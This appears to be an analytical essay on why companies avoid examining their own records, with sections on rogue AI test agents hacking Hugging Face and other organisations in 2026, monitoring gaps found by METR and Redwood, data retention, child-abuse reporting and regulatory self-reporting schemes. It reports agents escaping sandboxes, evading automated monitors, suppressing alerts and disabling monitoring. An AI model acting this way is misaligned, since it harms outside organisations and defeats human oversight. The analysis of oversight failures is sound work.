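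A rival with no self-harm classifier would have no such numbers for a jury to see, but this would protect it less than it might expect. Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone, so they could connect ChatGPT with his death without OpenAI's help. In terms of the worked example, the chance of tracing the harm was already high, and the flags mainly added evidence that the company knew. Families in Tumbler Ridge had no access to the killer's conversations. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has more to gain from not looking for threats against strangers than from not looking for suicidal users.

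### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

AI companies also keep records of what their own systems do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when hundreds of agents running on them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual product safeguards to measure what the models could do.

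OpenAI realised on July 20 that its own agents were responsible for the attack, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. The table combines OpenAI's account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

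| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security tool reported suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the agents' message board and let the test continue |
| July 5 | The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service | Security staff repaired the service, and testing resumed |
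| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping tests and traced the attack to OpenAI's agents the next day |

OpenAI had monitoring tools and people who responded to them. But the information was divided, as it was at JPMorgan, where analysts in London doubted Madoff's returns and compliance staff in America did not know about those doubts. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

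No public evidence shows that anyone ignored these signals for fear of what they would reveal. The on-call staff in June did have a reason to play down what they saw, because taking it more seriously would have meant stopping a test. Their response resembles TD Bank's reluctance to generate alerts that somebody would have to review, but it could also have been an ordinary mistake by people who did not yet know what the agents could do.

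Outside investigators have examined only part of what happened. OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control them. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and 700 that joined the attack. But Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. That week includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June or the discovery on July 19, so the investigation was not designed to establish who at OpenAI had seen the earlier signs and how they had interpreted them.

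The agents evaded automated checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A person who read a sample of the transcripts each day might have caught what the software missed. In a separate exercise that ended in August, researchers from METR and Redwood found gaps in the system OpenAI had used until July 21 to monitor its internal agents, and OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

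### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It contacted the organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

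Anthropic took about a day to find these incidents in records that had been available for up to three months, so the effort required is a poor explanation for why it hadn't looked sooner. Fear of the answer is also a poor explanation, because Anthropic searched within two days of learning that such a thing had happened elsewhere. Most likely, nobody thought to check. Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests both believed the machines had no internet access. Anthropic admits that both could have reviewed their logs more thoroughly and that monitoring them in real time would have helped.

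In that first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident, from January. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic said it had found these transcripts in August while assembling files for an upcoming outside investigation of the incidents by METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

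Finding the first three incidents was not expensive, and a company that wants to know whether it has a problem can start with a similarly small search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the case as a demonstration of how expensive it is to know, but the expense came from becoming reasonably confident that nothing else had happened.

The large scan's reliability depends on how well Claude judges what it reads. Anthropic tested newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on the three incidents it had found in July. They would have missed the one Anthropic considered most worrying, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was taking place in a simulation. The scan caught that incident but could have missed a subtler one. Many companies have the same weakness. CyberScoop's *California sues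 OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that groups such as METR have told Congress that leading developers mostly rely on other AI systems to watch models during testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

Anthropic also judged itself more harshly after looking more closely. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of an exercise. In September, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively and behaved recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs.

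A company that considered only its liability would probably not have searched its logs. The victims had not noticed the intrusions, so nobody was likely to trace them to Anthropic without its records, and each one it found added an organisation that might sue. Anthropic searched anyway, told the victims and then searched again. This counts against any simple model in which firms avoid knowledge whenever it can hurt them.

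The wider version of the model, which includes commercial gains and reputation, fits better. Anthropic presents itself as taking safety seriously, and in its July report it contrasted its "proactive review" with OpenAI's experience. Disclosure probably also did less harm to Anthropic than to OpenAI, which had already taken the worst of the publicity. And journalists and regulators were now looking for similar cases, which made it riskier to leave one undiscovered. These incentives don't show that Anthropic acted cynically, but they make its search weak evidence of what companies do when no rival has just had a scandal.

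Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. When a developer has said nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it searched and found nothing, found something it preferred to keep quiet, or never searched. Polinsky and Shavell's model of product testing has the same uncertainty, which makes it easy for a firm that has not looked to stay silent.

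OpenAI also widened its search. In updates to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used exposed passwords or keys for a few accounts on other companies' services. Outside investigators later found ten more websites where the agents had left messages, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the most serious cases first and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour. Anyone can find the traces an agent leaves on a public website, even if its developer doesn't look, but traces in private chatbot conversations are much easier for a company to leave undiscovered.

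### California's complaint and METR's review

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under constant oversight, yet "ignored or missed signs" that the agents had escaped. Ignoring signs is a different failure from missing them, and Bonta does not say in that passage which one he is alleging.

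He also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published account, however, OpenAI says that an internal alert led its staff to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. In both versions, Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew who was behind it.

According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The others may have been minor, or OpenAI may have preferred not to discuss them. Bonta alleges that the company has refused to give him the details that would show which. OpenAI could give investigators a number only because it had found and counted the incidents,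 whereas a company that had never reviewed its tests could truthfully have said that it knew of none.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta draws on the company's own disclosures, including an October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. As with Meta's research on teenagers, findings that a company publishes can become evidence against it.

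The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of OpenAI's two named entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The total could be far larger if the court counted misled customers instead. The orders Bonta wants would force OpenAI to change how it tests models and give up profits from the alleged violations, and they probably matter more than the penalties.

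In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards would stop them. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

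This finding doesn't show that Anthropic kept its monitoring weak on purpose. The company had described the unflattering examples in its internal report and shown them to a critic. It could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. METR did make small changes to the wording after hearing from the company. An outsider with no access would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did.

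Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check what the company had failed to record or had left out of the report. METR has more to work from in its investigation of the four break-ins, because Anthropic has agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and to let its employees share confidential information. METR can therefore ask whether anyone had noticed the open internet connection before July and, if so, why they did not pursue it.

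## Retention, scanning and encryption: companies that cannot see

OpenAI and Anthropic could search past activity for dangerous users and rogue agents because they had stored records of what their systems did. A company can instead build its service so that it has little that it can examine. This may protect users from hackers, governments and the company's own staff, but it can also have the same effect as refusing to run a scan, even if no one at the company makes that decision.

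### What each design leaves to examine

| Design | How it limits the company | Detection that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | It deletes conversations after a set period, often 30 days | Any search before deletion, and longer storage of flagged conversations |
| Zero retention | It deletes each exchange once the model has answered | A classifier that runs before the deletion |
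| End-to-end encryption | Only the users' devices hold the keys | Scanning on the device, reports from recipients, and unencrypted data such as profile pictures |
| Sealed hardware | The processor hides the data from the machine's owner | A classifier inside the sealed area that sends out a limited alert |
| Published weights | Other people run the model on their own machines | Tests before release, and checks by whoever hosts the model |

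End-to-end encryption suits messages between people, because the company only has to carry them. A chatbot has to read a message to answer it, so a company that wants to be unable to read the conversation must run the model on the user's device or in sealed hardware. In sealed hardware, the processor decrypts the message only inside a protected area and proves to the user's device which software is running there. Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can support strong safety checks without routine human access, but also lists unsolved problems, including how to handle appeals and incidents. The processor's proof could also help with oversight if outsiders can use it to confirm that the software includes a classifier.

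A classifier that checks each exchange separately and keeps no record will miss patterns across exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each has a 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 will. Unless the company kept the requests, it would see at most 300 apparently unrelated refusals rather than 300 similar attempts from one account.

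### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Businesses usually connect their software to a model through an API, a channel for automated requests. OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. OpenAI can approve a customer for zero retention, which keeps prompts and answers out of those logs. The customer then becomes responsible for its users' conduct and for any reporting the law requires. Consumer ChatGPT accounts have never had this option, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

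Anthropic also offers zero retention to approved business customers, but according to its *API and data retention*, the company normally requires 30 days of storage for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies make exceptions for material their software flags.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it may keep despite zero retention | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, for staff to review | Flagged exchanges, for up to two years, and classifier results |
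| When it can withdraw zero retention | For particular customers and models, to investigate or prevent severe risks, with written notice | At any time, for customers who have it temporarily on the most capable models |
| Who learns of a problem under its newest system | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity | The customer gets the alert, and no Anthropic employee has to review it |

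The newest systems came out of a dispute with customers. Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they could not let a supplier store confidential data, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. In August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero retention and to use only software to look for patterns across exchanges. Within weeks, Anthropic announced a similar system, in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and gave eligible customers zero retention until the system was ready.

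Anthropic had chosen to see more at some cost to its sales, which is the opposite of strategic ignorance. Customers with their own duties of confidentiality pressed it to see less, and this pressure was harder to resist because a competitor was willing to meet their demands.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the new system looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen passwords. Sending the alert to the customer works well if a thief is using the customer's account, but badly if the customer is planning the attack or would rather not know what its employees are doing. Under OpenAI's version, OpenAI can cut off such a customer, but it would not know whom to warn from an alert that contains only a category and a severity. Under both systems, an investigator with a court order could still get the records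 from the customer, unless the customer has deleted them.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's records

A copyright lawsuit gave companies another reason to store less. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in May 2025 federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. This included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI had promised to erase within 30 days. The publishers suing OpenAI argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI called the order a threat to its users' privacy, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld it.

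The order ended in the autumn, when Wang approved an agreement that let OpenAI resume normal deletion from September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue saving the output of accounts the publishers had identified. The publishers also obtained a separate order, which Stein upheld in January 2026, for a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

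Business customers with zero retention escaped the preservation order because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. Other companies could avoid such orders in the same way, and would take little legal risk if they decided early to store nothing. American courts generally allow routine deletion until a company should expect a lawsuit, and they reserve the harshest penalties for companies that destroy records to keep them from an opponent.

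Film studios accused TorrentSpy, a search engine, of helping people pirate films. In 2007, a federal court in California ordered it to start recording visitor data that it had never stored. TorrentSpy blocked American users rather than record the data.

### Who looks for images of child abuse

Companies' handling of child sexual abuse material shows how they behave when the law requires them to report what they find but not to look for it. American providers must tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse, when they become aware of such material. The same statute says they do not have to search for it, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government forced companies to search, courts might treat them as its agents, and defendants could then argue that the evidence came from a warrantless search.

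Checking uploads for known child sexual abuse material takes unusually little effort. NCMEC gives companies a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known images and videos, and software can compare each upload with the list. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies are registered to report, but only 78 use its list and just over 300 filed any reports in 2025. Some companies may use other lists, and many may not host images.

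The table's 2023 figures come from a complaint by the West Virginia Attorney General (2026), except WhatsApp's, which comes from Engadget's *Apple accused of underreporting suspected CSAM on its platforms*. Meta's 2025 figure comes from The Washington Times (2026) and Amazon's from NCMEC. OpenAI, in *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic publish their own.

| Company | Period | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
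| Apple | 2023 | 267 |
| Google | 2023 | 1.47 million |
| Meta | 2023 | 30.6 million |
| WhatsApp (part of Meta's total) | 2023 | Nearly 1.4 million |
| Meta | 2025 | Nearly 11 million |
| Amazon AI Services | 2025 | More than 1.1 million |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 15,079 |

Apple's figure is too low to reflect how much abuse material its users had. Police in England and Wales recorded 337 offences involving abuse images and Apple's services between April 2022 and March 2023, according to heise online's *Reporting of abuse images*. That is more than Apple reported worldwide in 2023.

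Meta's reports have fallen since 2023 for at least two reasons. The company began encrypting Messenger conversations by default, and NCMEC let companies combine reports about the same viral image. Amazon's reports concerned images in data collected for training AI, and contained nothing that could help the police find an offender or a victim. As with the banks' defensive filings, the high number of reports does not show that the search was useful.

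OpenAI's count rose by 69 percent from the 75,027 reports it made in the first half of 2025. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection. At Anthropic, hash matching, which checks images against a list of known ones, produced 84 percent of the reports in the first half of 2026, and a classifier for new images produced another 13 percent. No such list exists for threats of violence, because people phrase them differently each time. A company that matches images cheaply may therefore still find it expensive to look for the dangerous users in the earlier example.

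Since 2024, companies have also had to report child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children, but only when they learn of them. Platforms' reports of trafficking still rose more than tenfold, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Much of the rise probably came from large platforms that already had staff looking for abuse and now had to report what they found. The counts don't show whether any smaller company decided to look less.

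### Apple's scanning plan

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan, which it never carried out, to search its users' photos. iPhones would compare pictures with a database of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's storage service. Apple would learn nothing about pictures that didn't match, and could examine matching pictures only after an account had passed a threshold, which it put at about 30 matches. An employee would then check the pictures before Apple reported the account to NCMEC.

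Some child safety groups supported the plan. Privacy advocates attacked it because the search would run on people's own phones, as BNN Bloomberg (2026) recounts. They also feared that governments would demand that Apple add other pictures to the database, such as images used by protesters. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022, around the time it introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. It later argued that scanning stored data would create new openings for thieves and could lead to wider surveillance.

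Victims of abuse sued Apple in a federal class action, arguing that it had designed iCloud defectively by leaving out readily available detection tools. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 under Section 230. The victims had sought $32.8 billion, according to *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple* (Chawake, 2026). Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reports that the judge wrote that they "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act. Goldman, the law professor who doubts that lawsuits are a good way to regulate chatbots, expects an appeal. In comments quoted in *Apple Sued for Not Searching iCloud for CSAM* on Michael Tsai's blog, he considers encryption the main reason for Apple's choices and criticises the judge for treating it as an afterthought.

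West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. The state argues that Apple's reputation for privacy gives it cover for a defective product (Varona, 2026, *Apple Knowingly Hosts Child Porn On ICloud, W.Va. AG Says*). Apple tried to move the case to federal court and failed, so a state court will hear it. The complaint quotes an Apple executive who worked on fraud and who, in a chat with a colleague, called the company the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". The message is evidence of what he believed rather than of what Apple had measured.

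Apple probably dropped its scanning plan largely because of a public outcry about privacy. Cost does not explain the decision, because Apple had already designed the tool. Fear of liability is not an obvious explanation either, because Section 230 protected Apple whether or not it scanned, and the duty to report would have cost it little. But Apple's record on scanning is inconsistent. It has scanned iCloud email attachments for known abuse images since 2019, and it holds the keys to the photos of users who have not turned on the stronger encryption. It could search those photos on its own servers, as some competitors do with the photos they store.

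### The case for not looking

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, abuse and thoughts of suicide, sometimes because they could not bear to tell a person. A company that searches for a few dangerous users has to process everyone's conversations, and someone has to read the ones its software flags. Stored conversations can also leak, and they mention friends and relatives who never agreed to the company's terms.

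Most of the people flagged would be harmless. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone planning violence, and a classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Out of 100 million conversations, it would flag 900 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be correct. Human reviewers would clear many of the harmless ones, but they make mistakes too. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about a tenth of those that users appealed, though it bans accounts for many reasons besides violence.

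Governments can use whatever a company collects. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. These numbers are small for a service of its size, but Apple, which has stored people's data for longer, received secret national security orders for content from at least 75,500 accounts in the first half of 2025. A classifier trained to find plans for murder could be retrained to find plans for a protest, or to find gay users in a country that imprisons them. A company that has no scanner and no records can refuse such a demand more easily.

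Scanning may also drive away the people it is meant to help. A teenager who expects the police to come if he mentions suicide may say nothing, and then neither the chatbot nor a reviewer can direct him to a crisis line. Visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, even though reading them was legal. If dangerous users switch to models that run on their own computers, the company can no longer see their conversations, but it still scans everyone else's.

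Sometimes the law forbids a company to look for abuse. European privacy rules prevented messaging services from scanning for child abuse until a temporary exemption, which expired on April 3, 2026. When the same rules first took effect in December 2020, reports concerning the European Union fell by about 58 percent until the exemption arrived, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. A company that stops scanning for this reason is obeying the law, but this does not help the children in the images.

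### Telling privacy from an excuse

These are all good reasons for a company to limit what it sees, but a company that is afraid of what it would find can give the same ones. The best evidence of its motive is often how else it uses the data. A company that already scans for payment fraud, or analyses conversations to choose advertisements or design new features, can hardly call a safety scan too intrusive. A mistaken advertisement does far less harm than a mistaken visit from the police, though. That is a reason to be careful about reporting users, but a weak reason not to find out how common a danger is.

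To adapt the free-scan test to this problem, suppose someone offers the chatbot company a scan that runs inside sealed hardware, reveals no names or messages, and returns only the number of conversations that appear to involve planned violence. A company concerned only about its users' privacy would have little reason to refuse, but one worried about liability might well do so, because the number alone could convince a jury that the company knew it had a problem.

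Investigators can also ask what the company gave up by deleting conversations. If it could have used them to train models or sell advertising, deleting them costs it money, which makes its concern for privacy more believable. If it deletes only the safety team's copy, the deletion protects nobody's privacy. A promise of privacy is also more convincing if the company made it when it launched the product, rather than after its first lawsuit or an alarming internal report.

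A company that sincerely wants privacy can still check the material its design lets it see. WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, but it checks unencrypted material such as profile and group pictures and acts on reports from people in the conversation. Through these methods, it made nearly 1.4 million reports of its own in a year when Apple, which could open most of the photos it stored, made 267.

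## Field studies of rules meant to make firms look

Regulators in other fields have tried for decades to make it safer or more profitable for companies to look for their own problems. Much of the research on the results of these efforts concerns pollution. In the early 1990s, American companies complained that regulators punished them for investigating themselves. Colorado, for instance, fined the brewer Coors after the company reported emissions it had discovered on its own.

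The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which resembles composite liability. The EPA divides a fine into a part that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law and a part that punishes it. The EPA waives the whole punitive part if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 21 days, corrected it within 60 and met several other conditions. If the company found the violation some other way, the EPA waives 75 percent of that part. The policy is still in force, and the EPA has updated its guidance as part of a "renewed emphasis" on it.

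### What companies disclosed

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared about 3,400 disclosed violations from 137 Audit Policy cases with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

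| | Disclosed under the policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Emissions and other violations | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court cases |

In one large case, the telephone company GTE confessed that it had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

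The design of the discount may explain the pattern, because it removes only the punitive part of the fine. By Arlen and Kraakman's condition for self-reporting, disclosure is then cheaper only if the EPA's chance of finding the violation without the company's help is greater than the share of the fine that the company still pays after disclosing. In GTE's case, the punitive part was $2.38 million and the rest only $52,264, so disclosure made sense if the EPA had more than about a 2 percent chance of finding out. But if a company has saved a lot of money by not installing a filter, and those savings make up two thirds of its fine, it should disclose only if the EPA's chance is above two thirds.

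Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation, and they offer others. Missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than a leak, and admitting to a leak may help neighbours sue. Some companies may also have disclosed trivial violations to distract the EPA from serious ones. The policy also excludes violations that cause serious harm, so companies had little reason to report the worst ones under it.

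The data leave out companies that found a leak, fixed it and told nobody, although finding and fixing problems may be the most useful thing an audit can achieve. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest dropping the disclosure requirement and reducing a company's fine whenever its own investigation helped the EPA catch it. This would remove the penalty for looking without asking the company to confess. An AI regulator that copied the EPA's discount for disclosure might receive many reports of incomplete logs and few reports of dangerous users whom a company had overlooked.

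### Inspections and disclosure

If companies weigh the discount against the chance of being caught, more inspections should produce more disclosures. *Turning Themselves In*, an early version of a study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled them out for special scrutiny. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007), a study of hazardous waste, likewise found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose.

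*Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no such effect. It compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had not used it and had been caught breaking environmental law. But companies that get caught have probably been inspected more often than most, so this comparison could hide an effect that would appear in a comparison with companies in general.

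The studies that did find an effect have their own weakness, because regulators inspect the facilities they suspect, and those may simply have more to disclose. Still, the positive results are consistent with how a penalty discount works, since it is worth more to a firm that is likely to be caught. An AI company that no inspector visits has much less reason to disclose, even if the discount is large.

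### Whether companies that disclosed became cleaner

A company might disclose a violation because it has started to monitor itself seriously, or because it wants to look as if it has. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tried to tell which by following 688 facilities that had disclosed violations. They matched each one with facilities in the same industry that had not disclosed but had the same record of air-pollution inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. They then compared how often the two groups had abnormal releases of toxic chemicals (from a ruptured tank, for example), which internal audits can help prevent.

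| Change after disclosure, relative to similar facilities | Abnormal releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | Down 20% | Down 17% |
| Facilities with a clean recent record | Down 23% | Down 23% |
| Facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action | No clear change | No clear change |

The regulators seem to have judged the companies well, since they eased scrutiny only for those that improved. But one inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that had disclosed a violation, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that made one mistake was probably making others.

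Stafford also found that regulators inspected facilities less after a disclosure, but in her data the facilities with poor records benefited most. If so, a facility with a poor record could avoid some inspections by disclosing a minor violation. The two studies cover different laws and use different methods, so each could be right about the law it covers. Together they suggest that regulators should not reward disclosure with fewer inspections unless they can tell whether the company has changed its behavior.

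Matching cannot establish what caused the improvement. A facility with a new manager who cares about safety may start to audit, disclose what it finds and have fewer accidents, but some of that drop would have happened without any discount. Companies also report their own abnormal releases, so a facility that searches more carefully may report releases it used to miss, which would make its improvement appear smaller than it was.

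### Privileges for self-testing

Many states went further than the EPA by adopting the audit privileges that Arlen and Kraakman criticised. By August 2001, the EPA listed 25 such states, 20 of which also gave companies that reported violations some immunity from penalties. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared toxic emissions and government inspections across states and industries from 1989 to 2003. It found that audit privileges and limited immunity reduced both, while sweeping immunity increased both. A company that pays nothing for the accidents it reports has less reason to prevent them, which may explain why regulators had to inspect more in states with sweeping immunity.

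Short and Toffel, by contrast, found some evidence that immunity made companies more likely to disclose, but no evidence that a state privilege did. This is consistent with the fall in pollution, because Short and Toffel counted disclosures to the federal EPA, and emissions also fall when a company uses a protected audit to find a leak and fixes it without telling the EPA. But states did not adopt these laws at random. A state whose industries were already investing in cleaner equipment might also have been more willing to trust those industries.

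Lenders have had a narrower privilege since 1996 under the two main federal laws against lending discrimination. A bank can send trained White and Black testers to its branches to ask for loans while claiming similar finances. If staff treat them differently, regulators and applicants who sue generally cannot obtain the results to prove discrimination. In return, the bank must take appropriate corrective action when the test shows that it more likely than not broke the law. It also loses the privilege if it uses the results to defend itself.

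The privilege covers only tests that produce facts the bank's records do not already contain. A statistical analysis of the bank's loan files is not protected, because regulators could do it themselves. A similar rule for the chatbot company would protect an experiment in which staff pose as violent users to see how the chatbot answers, but not a scan of stored conversations, which is the search the company's lawyers were worried about.

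Hardly anything is publicly known about how often lenders use the privilege or whether it reduces discrimination. Secrecy makes it difficult for researchers to study the effect on discrimination, but finding out how often lenders use the privilege should be easier. The privilege does not hide whether a bank ran a test, how the bank ran it or what period the test covered, so regulators could ask every lender and publish the totals.

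### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976, the FAA made NASA responsible for collecting the reports, since NASA had the expertise to study them and no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns, and returns a dated strip from the form to the pilot as proof of filing.

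If the FAA later learns of the mistake from another source, such as an air traffic controller, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within 10 days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. Reporting therefore helps pilots most when they expect to be caught, whereas the chatbot company's records are most dangerous to it when nobody else can trace the harm.

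NASA has received well over a million reports and has used them to issue warnings about confusing charts, faulty procedures and other hazards. Nobody knows what share of mistakes pilots report, so the number of reports cannot show how common a mistake is. The fall in airline accidents since 1976 does not show how much the system helped either, because aircraft, training and cockpit warning devices improved over the same years.

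Airlines have similar protection for data that is recorded automatically. Many routinely analyse flight recordings for signs of danger, such as landings that are too fast. Since 2001, the FAA has promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The airline must have a plan for correcting the problems it finds and must share combined data with the FAA. This may be the closest precedent for logs of what AI agents do. However, pilots and airlines have a stronger motive to look for danger than most AI companies, because the pilots and the airline's customers are on the plane.

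### Leniency and rewards for informants

Companies that fix prices usually know what they are doing, so antitrust enforcers have concentrated on getting them to confess. The Justice Department has offered leniency since 1978, but at first it received only about one application a year. In 1993, it made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, so each member of a cartel had to worry that another would confess first. Applications rose to more than one a month.

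Nathan Miller studied 20 years of American price-fixing cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). The number of cartels discovered rose just after the 1993 leniency reform and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if leniency exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller estimated that the reform raised the detection rate by 62 percent and cut cartel formation by 59 percent. These figures depend on his model, because nobody can count undetected cartels. Steffen Brenner's 2009 study of the European Union's first leniency programme found that it shortened investigations, but found no clear evidence that it destabilised cartels.

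Leniency for the first company to report a cartel gives executives some reason to look for price fixing among their sales staff, because they cannot report a cartel they have not noticed. It works less well when no other company might report first. The Justice Department has also promised to reduce penalties or drop charges against companies that report their own foreign bribery and other corporate crimes, but there is much less evidence that this leads to more detection. Like these companies, an AI company that has missed a dangerous user usually has no accomplice who might report it first.

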